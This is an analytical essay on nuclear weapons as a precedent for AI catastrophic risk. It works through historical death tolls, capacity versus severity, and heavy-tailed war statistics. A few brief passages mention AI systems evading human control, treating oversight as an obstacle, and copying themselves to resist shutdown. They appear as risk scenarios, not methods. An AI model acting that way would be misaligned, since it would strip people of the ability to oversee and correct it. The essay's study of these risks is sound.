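# Nuclear Weapons as a Precedent for Catastrophic Risk from Advanced AI

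## What nuclear weapons changed and how the comparison with AI is used

Nuclear weapons get their explosive energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei (fission) or joining light ones (fusion). The United States tested the first one in July 1945 and dropped two on Japanese cities the following month. Nine countries have them today. They are the clearest case of a technology enabling people to cause a disaster far worse than any they had lived through, which is why people who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence keep returning to them.

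They are concerned with transformative AI, AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and above all with its tail risk, the risk from rare events far worse than the typical one. In 2023 many leading technologists signed an open letter that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison is now used well beyond this group. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds it everywhere in government rhetoric, policy debate and the press, and thinks it has won out over about fifty competing analogies, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress called for a race to advanced AI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. A few months later the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

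The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is popular, but it may still be unsound, and the people who make it may not all mean the same thing. Someone can accept that nuclear weapons made a new scale of disaster possible and still doubt that this has any bearing on a different technology eighty years later. Whether the comparison holds depends largely on what nuclear weapons changed.

### From fission to today's arsenals

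Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938. Physicists soon saw that one split could set off others, and that this chain reaction might power a bomb. On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project exploded its first device in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity. Hutterer (2022), in *Revising Trinity*, recounts that some of the project's scientists had predicted a yield of less than one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT), some had predicted as much as 45, and some had wondered whether the device would work at all. The official yield was 18.6 kilotons at first and 21 from 1963. A team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, has since reanalysed glass from the test site and estimates the yield at 24.8 kilotons, give or take 2.

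The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *Bombers Over Japan*, uses the Los Alamos estimate that the bomb's yield was 15 kilotons, give or take 3. Three days later the United States bombed Nagasaki with what Los Alamos National Laboratory describes as a copy of the Trinity device. Nobody knows exactly how many people the two bombs killed. In an article excerpted by the history site Bunk, Wellerstein finds that published death tolls cluster around 110,000, which goes back to estimates from the 1940s, and 210,000, which comes from a 1977 re-estimation.

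Hydrogen bombs, which add fusion to fission, came next. The "Mike" test of 1 November 1952 yielded 10.4 megatons, according to Brookings' *The “Mike” test, November 1, 1952*, or roughly 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. TIME reports that the experimental device weighed 82 tons and was not a deliverable weapon.

The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). By January 2026 it had fallen to an estimated 12,187. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) classes about 9,745 of those as available for military use, and the rest await dismantling. Warhead counts are only a rough guide to destructive power. Kristensen and colleagues warn against comparing today's total with those of the 1950s, because today's forces are vastly more capable.

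### Two death tolls

How far the potential death toll from nuclear arsenals exceeds that of past disasters depends first on the historical record. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 dead. It puts deaths in the Second World War at about 73 million, with estimates from 48 to 85 million, making it the deadliest war in absolute numbers. The Black Death may have killed more people. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020), which provides a companion dataset on epidemics, puts its death toll at 75 to 200 million.

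The Second World War killed about 3 percent of the people then alive, a much smaller share than the wars of the Three Kingdoms in third-century China, which killed nearly 19 percent by the middle estimate. Figures that old are unreliable, however. The An Lushan rebellion, an eighth-century Chinese civil war, is usually said to have killed 13 million people, but Cirillo and Taleb allow that the true number could be a tenth of that.

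The death toll of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia can only be estimated. Xia and colleagues calculated in 2022 that it could exceed 5 billion people, nearly seventy times the toll of the Second World War. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports this estimate along with the dissent of another team, which expects less soot and milder effects. CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia* describes the scenario behind the estimate as a week-long war with 4,400 weapons. About 360 million people would die directly, and the rest of the 5 billion would starve because smoke from the fires would block sunlight and cause harvests to fail.

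Most of the estimated 5 billion deaths would come from famine, the part of the calculation that scientists dispute. Even without the famine, the direct deaths would be about five times those of the Second World War. American officials had estimated death tolls of this order long before anyone modelled the smoke. Burr (2023) describes a 1958 report that imagined a war in 1961. In that scenario, a Soviet attack with 553 weapons kills 50 million of 179 million Americans. The American reply kills 71 million people in the Soviet-Chinese bloc at once, and the total there reaches 196 million after thirty days. The combined toll of 246 million is more than three times that of the Second World War.

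### Capacity, release and severity

All these figures describe wars that did not happen. The claim that nuclear weapons "made the world more dangerous" combines several questions with different answers, so it helps to use a separate term for each.

*Capacity* is the largest harm that a technology makes physically possible at a given time. *Release* is the event that turns capacity into actual harm. It can result from a person's decision, an accident or, with AI, the system's own action. *Severity* is the number of deaths if release happens.

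The severity of a nuclear war can fall far short of capacity. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) proposes four scenarios for researchers to model: an exchange of 2,000 warheads between major powers, one of 400, a regional war with 150, and a single detonation. All four are plausible with existing arsenals, so capacity is the same in each. The committee also thinks a country at war would more likely use around half of its arsenal than all of it, which some earlier studies had assumed. The toll of 5 billion is likewise the modelled severity of one particular war, so if the model is right, capacity is at least that large.

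In a single morning in 1945, the Trinity test changed mass nuclear destruction from something that might be impossible into a matter of money and time. An air force that had needed hundreds of bombers to destroy a city in a night now needed one aircraft and one bomb, and no law of physics limited how many bombs a country might build. In practice, the United States could do much less in August 1945, since it had only a handful of bombs. The 246 million deaths in the 1958 report presuppose years of production and the invention of the hydrogen bomb.

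Nuclear weapons have been used in war twice, both times deliberately and within four days. None has been used in war since 9 August 1945, even when stockpiles peaked in 1986. But producing and testing them exposed uranium miners, nuclear workers, soldiers and people downwind of test sites to harmful and sometimes deadly radiation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Remembering Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 75 Years After*.

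Two people can therefore agree on every date and number above and still disagree about whether the bomb changed everything or hardly anything, because one is judging by destructive capacity and the other by deaths. Even on the higher estimate, the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki were about 0.3 percent of the toll of the Second World War.

The same questions apply to AI, where the answers are much less certain. In their review, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins relay three routes from AI to global catastrophe. People might use it to wage more destructive wars or accidentally escalate a conflict with its help. It might advance other dangerous fields, such as biology, faster than people learn to govern them. Or people might lose control of a system with superhuman planning ability that comes to treat human oversight as an obstacle. In a deliberate attack with an AI-designed pathogen, AI adds to people's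 capacity for harm but a person still chooses to release the pathogen, whereas loss of control could lead to catastrophe without anyone choosing it. The review also notes that many research leaders consider such outcomes highly unlikely.

### Reference classes, base rates and existence proofs

When forecasters face something new, they usually take a starting estimate from a set of past cases, called a *reference class*. A couple who want to know how long their new kitchen will take can use their neighbours' kitchens as the reference class, which is generally a better guide than the builder's estimate. A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred within such a class. If 12 of the last 60 morning trains ran late, the base rate of lateness is one in five, and a commuter can plan around it without knowing why trains run late.

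An *existence proof* requires much less historical evidence. It is a single case that shows that something can happen, but not how often it does. If one dog learns to open the fridge, its owner knows that dogs can do this and has a reason to buy a latch, but doesn't know what share of dogs can.

Choosing the wrong reference class can do a lot of damage. Cirillo and Taleb say that people debating pandemics often make the harmful mistake of comparing deaths from infectious disease with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders. One person's fall doesn't cause another's, so annual totals stay near their average, but infections multiply, and a single outbreak can be far larger than all the smaller ones combined. A forecaster who puts both in one class will consider almost any precaution against epidemics excessive.

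Nuclear weapons show that at least one technology has raised destructive capacity far above the historical record. Estimating a base rate from them requires choosing a reference class. They are a rare exception among all inventions, but almost the only weapons with which a few people can destroy a city in minutes. The history of nuclear weapons does not settle which class AI belongs to, and the starting estimate of its risk depends heavily on that choice.

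### What scholars use the comparison for

Most published work uses the comparison to draw lessons for governing AI, not to assess catastrophic risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw such lessons from the nuclear past and sorted them into four problem areas.

The comparison between nuclear technology and AI is used in four areas. Work on the early development of transformative technologies looks back at the years when scientists could see the bomb coming and some tried to prevent or control it. In a 2022 study, for example, Toby Ord takes Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project as a warning to AI developers who plan to leave safety research until shortly before they reach powerful AI, because rivals would be close behind and there would be little time. In international security and strategy, Hendrycks and colleagues adapt nuclear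 deterrence to AI and suggest that rival states could threaten each other's AI infrastructure. Work on international institutions and agreements considers, among other questions, whether AI needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. Most of these analyses stress how poorly that model fits AI. Work on domestic safety regulation draws more on nuclear power stations than on bombs. One proposal would require AI developers to demonstrate in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold, as nuclear operators must.

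Hatz's main finding is that comparing AI with nuclear weapons serves several purposes that do not require the two technologies to be closely alike. This is a reply to critics, who often object that they are too different for the comparison to work. The comparison provides concepts for describing rivalry between states and cautionary examples of approaches that failed. It also widens the range of proposals that people will discuss, since statesmen in the 1940s seriously considered handing atomic energy to an international body. For Hatz, even discovering that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI counts as a lesson.

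This is a fair defence of the comparison as a source of policy ideas, because a diplomat can learn from a failed treaty whatever it was about. It does not help much with estimating the size of the risk, since dissimilar cases would give a forecaster the wrong base rate. Two cautions that Hatz collects from the literature also matter more for such estimates. Ord points out that history offers no direct counterfactuals, so nobody can rerun the years since 1945 to see how often they end in nuclear war. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the sample is a single case.

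Hatz's review includes only works that make explicit recommendations for governing AI or reducing its risks. It leaves out papers that only estimate the danger, so it cannot show that scholars have neglected the size of the risk. The 43 works it covers tend to cite the magnitude of potential harm as a reason for making the comparison. Newer work does this too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives as its first reason for choosing nuclear precedents that nuclear arms control deals with existential-level risks comparable to those from military AI. That may be a sensible premise for a paper about arms control, but an argument that assumes the risks are comparable cannot also establish that they are, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

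People disagree about what the bomb implies for the size of the risk from AI, which is a narrower question than most of this literature asks. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) treats the nuclear comparison as one view among several, alongside AI as transformation and AI as continuity. Some argue that the bomb shows a new technology can make possible a disaster far larger than any on record, so the absence of an AI catastrophe so far offers little reassurance. Sceptics respond that the bomb barely changed the record of actual deaths, and that forecasters should give more weight to what happened than to what could have happened. Others would drop the comparison and group AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computing, which are used across most of the economy and whose harms and benefits spread through society over decades.

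## The case that past death tolls set no ceiling

People who think the bomb should change estimates of AI risk argue that past death tolls don't limit how many people AI could kill. No recorded war or other disaster has killed more than about 200 million people, but a forecaster who took the deadliest past disaster as the limit in 1938 would soon have been badly wrong. By 1958 American officials were imagining a war that killed 246 million, and the highest estimate for a nuclear war today is above 5 billion.

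### From the bomb to AI

This idea predates most worry about AI. In 1982 the journalist Jonathan Schell argued that a nuclear war might destroy the ozone layer and make human life on Earth impossible, as The New York Review of Books recounts. A year later the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues proposed that smoke from a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter". The resulting famine accounts for most of the deaths in today's highest estimates.

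In *The Precipice*, a general account of risk, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) dates a new age of humanity from the first atomic explosion, because from then on people might be able to destroy themselves. "Nuclear weapons were a discontinuous change in human power," he writes. At Hiroshima, one bomb did the damage of thousands of conventional bombs, and within a few years one hydrogen bomb held more energy than all the explosives of the Second World War. Ord expects the threats from biotechnology and AI to resemble nuclear weapons more than climate change, because he thinks they will come from sudden breakthroughs and the actions of a few rather than from the combined small effects of everyone's choices.

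His reason for fearing AI in particular does not depend on nuclear weapons, though. He argues that people run the planet because of their mental abilities, and that if machines surpass them in general intelligence, it is unclear why people would stay in charge. The history of nuclear weapons makes this claim easier to take seriously, but it is not evidence that the claim is true.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) wrote that nuclear weapons had given humanity the ability to destroy itself for the first time, and that AI was "poised to become a powerful technology with destructive potential similar to nuclear weapons". They granted that the AI systems of 2023 were not advanced enough to contribute to every risk on their list. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) ranked superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans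 at nearly all cognitive tasks, as the most precarious technology since the nuclear bomb. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Rutherford said this in 1933, five years before fission was discovered.

The physicist Michael Nielsen gives the fullest recent version of this argument in *Which Future?* (2026). He observes that the great powers of 1900 could cause enormous mayhem but could not have ended humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, though maintaining the threat took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. The possibility had existed all along, and physicists had found it. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would search for such possibilities ten or a hundred times faster, and he thinks it very likely that it would find some that are cheap and easy to use. He offers his graphs of this process as aids to intuition, not as rigorous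 models.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside state that nuclear weapons gave humanity the ability to destroy itself, while Ord writes only that they *might* have. Ord's claim is easier to defend, since even a war that killed 5 billion people would leave some 3 billion alive. The case against a ceiling holds even if humanity would survive, because it requires only a possible death toll well above the record.

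### What the argument proves

Set out as premises, the strongest form of the argument is quite modest:

1. Before 1945, no disaster on record had killed more than about 200 million people.
2. Within about fifteen years, nuclear weapons made it physically possible for one war to kill more than that.
3. So a new technology can raise capacity above everything in the record.
4. Transformative AI would be a new technology, and nobody has shown that its capacity must stay below the record.
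5. So the record cannot serve as a ceiling on the harm AI could do.

A single counterexample is enough to refute the rule that no technology can make possible anything worse than what has already happened. Nobody has tested the figure of 246 million, but blast and heat are the best understood effects of nuclear weapons, and later estimates of direct deaths are even higher. Past death tolls were a poor guide to how bad a war could be even without nuclear weapons. The Second World War killed more people than any earlier war, and conventional weapons, hunger and disease caused nearly all of those deaths.

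The argument is weakest in its fourth premise, where the claim about AI describes what people don't know. Nobody has proved a limit on the harm from most technologies that don't exist yet, and most of them will never kill anyone. A forecaster who accepts the argument therefore can't rule out an AI catastrophe larger than any on record, but would need a separate reason to expect one. That reason has to come from a specific mechanism, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI system that evades human control, and from evidence that the mechanism would work.

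The bomb shows that a catastrophe could exceed past death tolls, but not how likely that is, even for nuclear war. People chose it for the comparison because it is extreme. Ord describes the great risks as unprecedented, so there is no long-run frequency from which to estimate them. He presents his numbers as best guesses and does not claim that extinction is the most likely outcome.

### How a short record hides the worst wars

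New technology and chance are two reasons why the worst event so far may be a bad guide to the worst event possible. If very large wars are rare enough, two thousand years may not have been long enough to see one. The statisticians Cirillo and Taleb estimate how much this affects the average death toll.

Cirillo and Taleb start with 565 conflicts since the year 1 and scale each death toll to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion. The Second World War killed about 73 million of the 2.3 billion people then alive, so it counts as roughly 228 million deaths. The wars of the Three Kingdoms, with 38 million dead in a world of 202 million, count as 1.35 billion. This scaling makes old wars look very large, and Cirillo and Taleb have some sympathy with critics who ask why only relative numbers should matter. They also run the analysis on unscaled figures and get similar results.

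The scaled tolls have a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme events account for most of the total. In such data, the chance that a toll exceeds *x* often falls in proportion to *x* to the power −*a*, where *a* is called the tail exponent. The smaller *a* is, the more slowly the chance falls and the heavier the tail. If *a* is below 1, the average is infinite, so however many wars a historian records, a later one will eventually be large enough to raise the average again.

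For wars this is impossible, because no war can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore set an upper bound, *H*, equal to the world population. Their statistical tools work best on quantities that have no upper bound, so they stretch the scale near *H* with a logarithm:

φ(Y) = L − H · log((H − Y) / (H − L))

Here *Y* is the toll of a war and *L* is the smallest toll in the analysis. The formula barely changes the tolls of ordinary wars. A toll of 10 million stays at about 10 million, and that of the Second World War rises from 228 million to about 232 million. The toll of the Three Kingdoms rises from 1.35 billion to 1.5 billion. A war that killed 7 billion of the world's 7.2 billion people would have a transformed toll of nearly 26 billion, and one that killed everybody would have an infinite one. The transformed tolls have no ceiling, but converting them back into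 actual deaths never gives a number larger than the world's population.

Next they fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for values above a high threshold, to the stretched tolls of all wars above 145,000 dead. The shape parameter, which governs the tail, is 1.59, so the tail exponent *a* (1 divided by the shape) is about 0.63. With that exponent, roughly one in four wars that kill at least 10 million people (at today's population) would kill at least 100 million. The raw counts show a similar ratio for smaller wars. Wars with at least 1 million scaled deaths began every 13 years on average, and wars with at least 10 million began every 52 years, or about one-fourth as often.

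In the last step, Cirillo and Taleb convert the fitted curve back into real deaths and calculate its average, which they call the *shadow mean* because the data do not show it directly. For wars above the threshold of 145,000 deaths, the shadow mean is 36.9 million, which is 2.08 times the average of the observed wars (the sample mean) of 17.7 million. The ratio falls from 2.88 with a threshold of 50,000 deaths to 1.85 with a threshold of a million. Putting the published parameters into the published formula gives about 30.5 million instead of 36.9 million, which would lower the ratio to about 1.7 but still leave the observed average well below the fitted one.

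Most of the gap comes from wars that have not happened. On the fitted curve, about one in 200 wars above the threshold would kill more than 19 percent of humanity, a larger share than any war in the dataset. These wars would account for around three fifths of the curve's average. A sample of a few hundred wars can easily include none of them, in which case its average is far too low.

Ancient death tolls are unreliable, so Cirillo and Taleb tested whether bad data could have produced the result. They built 100,000 versions of the dataset, each with up to a tenth of the larger wars removed at random, and the shape parameter stayed above 1 in more than 99 percent of them. Using a different estimate for the Second World War hardly changed it. Using only the wars since 1500 lowered it to 1.47, still well above 1. These are good checks against missing wars and wrong numbers, but they cannot show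 whether wars fought with new weapons would follow the same curve.

### What a higher maximum does to the average

Cirillo and Taleb's method has a consequence that matters for new technology, because their average depends on *H*. A simplified version of their model makes the relationship easy to see. Suppose that every war in question kills at least *L* people, that none can kill more than *H*, and that between those limits the chance of exceeding *x* is (x/L) to the power −*a*. The average toll is then *L* plus the area under that curve:

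average = L + ∫ (x/L)^(−a) dx, from L to H

average = L + L^a · (H^(1−a) − L^(1−a)) / (1 − a)

When *a* is below 1 and *H* is much larger than *L*, the term with *H* swamps the others, which leaves

average ≈ L^a · H^(1−a) / (1 − a)

So the average grows in proportion to *H* to the power (1 − *a*). The exact formula in the paper contains the same power of *H*. When Cirillo and Taleb raise *H* from 7.2 to 9 billion, the shadow mean rises by 9.5 percent, compared with the 8.6 percent that the shortcut predicts.

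With *a* at 0.63, the power is 0.37, so a technology that raises the reachable maximum tenfold multiplies the average toll by 10^0.37, or about 2.3. A hundredfold increase, roughly the step from the 73 million dead of the Second World War to everyone alive in 2015, multiplies the average by about 5.5. The average grows much more slowly than the maximum because tolls near the maximum remain rare. With a thinner tail, it would barely grow. If *a* were 2, the average would be about twice the minimum toll whether the maximum was a million or a billion times that minimum.

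This is an illustration, not a forecast, because it assumes that the tail keeps its shape when the maximum rises, and nobody has data on that. Even for past wars, the tail's shape is uncertain. Within two standard errors of the published estimate, a tenfold higher maximum could multiply the average by 1.8 to 2.9. Nuclear wars might also follow a different pattern, with many crises that kill no one and a few wars that kill hundreds of millions.

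Cirillo and Taleb's calculations set *H*, the maximum number of people a war could kill, at the 2015 population for all two thousand years. But their own remarks suggest that technology can change *H*. They note that a war involving the Romans could hardly have spread to the Americas, that a conflict in ancient Italy had no effect on people in Australia, and that only now do people have the connections and the technology to kill everyone. On that view, the real maximum for an ancient war was far below the world population, and it rose with ships, railways, aircraft and bombs. The fitted curve therefore mixes wars fought under very different limits. Those limits may have made the tail look thinner than it would be without them, although the wars since 1500, when the limits were higher, show a slightly thinner tail.

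The formula also complicates any direct argument from nuclear weapons to AI. If a nuclear war could already kill 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people, AI can raise the maximum toll by a factor of 1.6 at most, which would increase the average toll by only about a fifth. If the smoke matters little, and the true maximum is closer to the 360 million direct deaths in the same scenario, AI could raise the maximum 22-fold and the average threefold. People who accept the higher estimate for nuclear war must therefore attribute most of the extra danger from AI to a greater chance of catastrophe rather than a much worse worst case.

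### Extending the record of bioterrorism

A forecaster who accepts that past death tolls set no ceiling might still extrapolate their trend to disasters larger than any observed. Millett and Snyder-Beattie did this for biological weapons in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), using a calculation they call naive.

They assume one biological attack a year, in line with recent decades. Earlier research on terrorism with chemical and biological weapons had found a tail exponent of about 0.5, which makes an attack with ten times as many casualties about three times as rare. Extended far enough, this gives the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people as 5 billion to the power −0.5, or about 0.000014. They guess that one in ten such attacks would lead to extinction:

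1 attack a year × 0.000014 × 0.1 = 0.0000014

The annual risk of extinction from bioterrorism is then 1.4 in a million. For war, they use an exponent of 0.41 and one new war every two years. They also assume that biological weapons would be responsible for the deaths in a tenth of wars that kill more than 5 billion people, and that a tenth of those wars would end in extinction. This gives an annual extinction risk from biological warfare of about 0.5 in a million.

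The calculation extrapolates far beyond its evidence. One dataset that Millett and Snyder-Beattie use lists 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014, and only one, the American anthrax letters of 2001, killed anyone. Five people died, so the estimate involves an event a billion times as deadly. The calculation also switches from counting casualties to counting deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's example of an attack with over 1,000 casualties is one by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800, according to Hendrycks and colleagues in 2023.

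But a new technology would void a different assumption, that future attackers will have much the same means as past ones. The rate of one attack a year and the exponent of 0.5 both come from decades when, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie note, terrorists lacked the capabilities for a catastrophic attack. They say their historical data miss the main source of future risk, which is technology that would let far more people build advanced biological weapons. In remarks quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls biology "by far the area I'm most worried about" and suggests that unskilled attackers might gain the most from AI.

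Small changes to the inputs change the estimate greatly. Ten attacks a year instead of one would raise it tenfold. Lowering the exponent from 0.5 to 0.4, a change that would be hard to detect in so few incidents, would raise it more than ninefold. A technology that did both would raise the estimate from 1.4 in a million to about 130 in a million.

The estimate could also be too high for the past. In 2017 no known disease combined the worst levels of lethality, transmissibility and resistance to treatment, so an attacker in the 1990s probably had no means of killing 5 billion people. The formula still assigned such an attack a small chance, because a power law extends smoothly to larger death tolls whether or not anyone has a suitable weapon. The frequency it used also came from years when probably nobody had such a weapon.

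In an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median participant put the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100 at 2 percent, while the extrapolation gives about 0.014 percent for a century of bioterrorism. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that the survey answers were probably subjective and unreliable. Even so, the gap of more than a hundredfold shows how little the record constrains an estimate once people expect the technology to change.

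### Possible is not the same as likely

Any bus driver could steer sixty passengers off a bridge, and almost none do. Critics can likewise argue that showing AI could kill billions doesn't show how likely it is to do so. Nielsen, who finds it plausible that superintelligence could end humanity, reports that well-informed people disagree intensely about this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes a rogue AI copying itself and resisting shutdown as possible "in theory".

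The objection is logically correct, and Ord accepts it even for nuclear weapons. He puts the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would lead to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union between 10 and 50 percent. President Kennedy's guess was between one in three and even. Ord bases his estimate partly on the case of a Soviet submarine whose captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed, and only the refusal of the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who happened to be on board, prevented the launch. But Ord distinguishes the chance of war from the chance of extinction, which also depends on what the war would have done. He puts the risk of extinction or permanent collapse over the twentieth century at about 1 in 100.

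Near misses like this are evidence about the likelihood of nuclear war. They come from crises between governments with missiles on alert, so they would be evidence about AI risk only if AI's dangers arose in a similar way.

One common reply is that the stakes are so high that even a small chance matters. In its summary of the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, 80,000 Hours (2026) calculates that a 1 percent chance of human extinction amounts to roughly 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. That is true of the middle estimate of the war's deaths, 73 million, but not of the highest, 85 million. The arithmetic is correct, but the 1 percent is an assumption that the history of nuclear weapons does not supply. If the chance were one in a million, the expected toll would be 8,000.

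Millett and Snyder-Beattie have a better answer, which draws on earlier work by Ord and two colleagues. When someone calculates that a risk is tiny, the chance that the calculation is wrong can matter more than the result. Suppose an analyst puts the yearly risk of some disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the analysis is wrong and the true risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and about 10 of those 11 come from the possible mistake. The bomb is a good reason to doubt any analysis that treats past death tolls as a limit. But the result in this example depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which somebody has to defend. Otherwise the same reasoning would inflate the estimated risk from every new invention.

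When war deaths are heavy-tailed, the capacity to kill has some effect on expected deaths, but the frequency of large wars matters too. Expected deaths per year are the number of large wars per year times the average toll. If a tenfold higher maximum multiplies the average toll by 2.3, expected deaths still fall when large wars become less than about 43 percent as frequent as before. Nuclear weapons may have made large wars that much rarer by making governments more afraid to fight each other.

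It is hard to tell from the data whether nuclear weapons have changed the risk of large wars. Cirillo and Taleb find that wars with at least 5 million dead have begun 93 years apart on average, with gaps so irregular that the sixty-odd years without one by 2015 could easily be luck. Nielsen similarly regards the 81 years since Nagasaki as a pause and not an end to the danger. But the data don't support the view that the bomb transformed the risk of war, either. Cirillo and Taleb see no trend in the number of large conflicts since 1500, and the computer scientist Aaron Clauset has modelled the wars of the past two centuries as a stationary process, one whose underlying rates never change.

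## The case that nuclear weapons barely changed the record

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although governments have since built tens of thousands of them. Even if the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed 210,000 people, road crashes now kill that many worldwide in about nine weeks.

Sceptics can make a good argument from the fact that deaths did not rise with the capacity to kill. A forecaster who predicted deaths from capacity in 1950 would have been badly wrong for the next 76 years. Nuclear weapons, the most feared in history, are also the other side's best example, yet they seem to have had little effect on how many people die in wars.

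The long peace of the nuclear era may have been luck. Statisticians have debated this for more than a decade, mostly using data on wars of all kinds because there are no nuclear wars to count.

### Could the long peace be chance?

In 1986 the historian John Gaddis named the decades after the Second World War the "long peace" because the great powers had not fought each other directly, though there were many other wars. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) asked whether such a period could arise by chance if the risk of war never changed. He used a model from the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson that treats war as a stationary process, in which new wars begin at a constant average rate and their sizes follow a power law.

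Clauset used the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War dataset, which excludes wars with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. A power law with an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07 fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. This exponent describes the density, or how common wars of a particular size are. The tail exponent *a* is one lower, at about 0.53, which means that three in ten of the wars that pass a given death toll above 7,061 go on to pass ten times that toll.

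Clauset counted a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter of the 95 wars he studied. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated alternative histories by keeping the real starting years of the wars and drawing each war's size at random from the real list. In 62 percent of these histories, there was a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, so a peace like the post-war one could occur without any change in the underlying risk.

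The same model gives a 43 percent chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. Clauset also calculated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about 100 more years before it was statistically distinct from chance. If there were no large wars after 2003, it would reach that point only a few decades sooner. *A statistical look at the probability of future major wars* (2018), a news report on his earlier paper, puts the time needed at 100 to 140 years.

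So the record of large wars looks much as it might have without nuclear weapons. Clauset finds this stability odd, given how much population, trade and weapons changed over the same two centuries, and says he cannot explain it.

The 62 percent is the chance of a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years. If someone had chosen the years 1940 to 2003 in advance, and large wars had kept starting every 6.2 years on average, the chance of five or fewer would have been only about 5 percent. That figure is too low, because people named the long peace after noticing that it was quiet, but it shows how much the result depends on whether the period was chosen in advance. The 43 percent depends heavily on a single event. One war in 95 reached the size of the Second World War, and about 52 wars begin per century, so simple counting puts the chance of at least one that large in a century at 1 − (94/95)^52,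 or 42 percent.

### Battle deaths and total deaths

Clauset counts only battle deaths, which he puts at 16.6 million for the Second World War. Cirillo and Taleb include civilians and use a total of 73 million. Clauset's 43 percent is therefore not the chance of a war that kills 73 million people, and his tail exponent of 0.53 and their 0.63 are estimates of different quantities.

Recorded battle deaths can be a small fraction of all deaths in a war. The Correlates of War data list about 111,000 battle deaths for the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China, according to *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019), whereas the usual estimate of all deaths is about 20 million. Researchers still use battle deaths because armies count their own dead more reliably than anyone counts civilians, as *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset,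 Walter and colleagues, 2025) explains.

The restriction to battle deaths matters even more for nuclear war, because most of the dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki were civilians, and most of the dead in any attack on cities would be too. A dataset of battle deaths can show whether the bomb changed how often armies fight and how many soldiers die, but it does not measure the harm to civilians.

### Later reanalyses

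Several teams have since found signs of a change that Clauset did not. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) looked for a break in a series of 95 interstate wars from the same dataset, but modelled all the wars rather than only the largest. They found that a shift towards less deadly wars most likely came in 1950, though Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that it could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

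Fagan and colleagues used a method that assumes no particular distribution and allows any number of breaks. They found changes around 1910 and 1950, and less certain ones in the 1830s and in 1994. The 1910 and 1950 dates bracket the two world wars, which suggests that the violent period may have been the unusual one, and that what followed was partly a return to normal. If so, nuclear weapons are needed to explain less of the decline. Van Weezel's *Decline of war or end of positive check* (2020) dates the decline from 1947.

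The best case for a real decline comes from new data. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, argues that the Correlates of War list makes the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was. The list includes early wars only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states, so it has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. The paper instead uses Project Mars, a database of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. These wars began at a rate of 1.34 a year up to 1950. At that rate, about 82 would have begun in the next 61 years, but only 49 did. If the rate had stayed the same, the probability of so few wars would be less than 1 in 10,000.

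But the evidence for a decline weakens as the wars get bigger. Among wars with more than 4,178 soldiers killed, the median for the whole period, there were 28 after 1950, when about 40 would be expected at the pre-1950 rate. A gap that large would arise by chance roughly 3 times in 100. Wars with more than 100,000 killed show no decline. The database has ten in the 151 years to 1950 and four in the 61 years after, or about one every 15 years in both periods.

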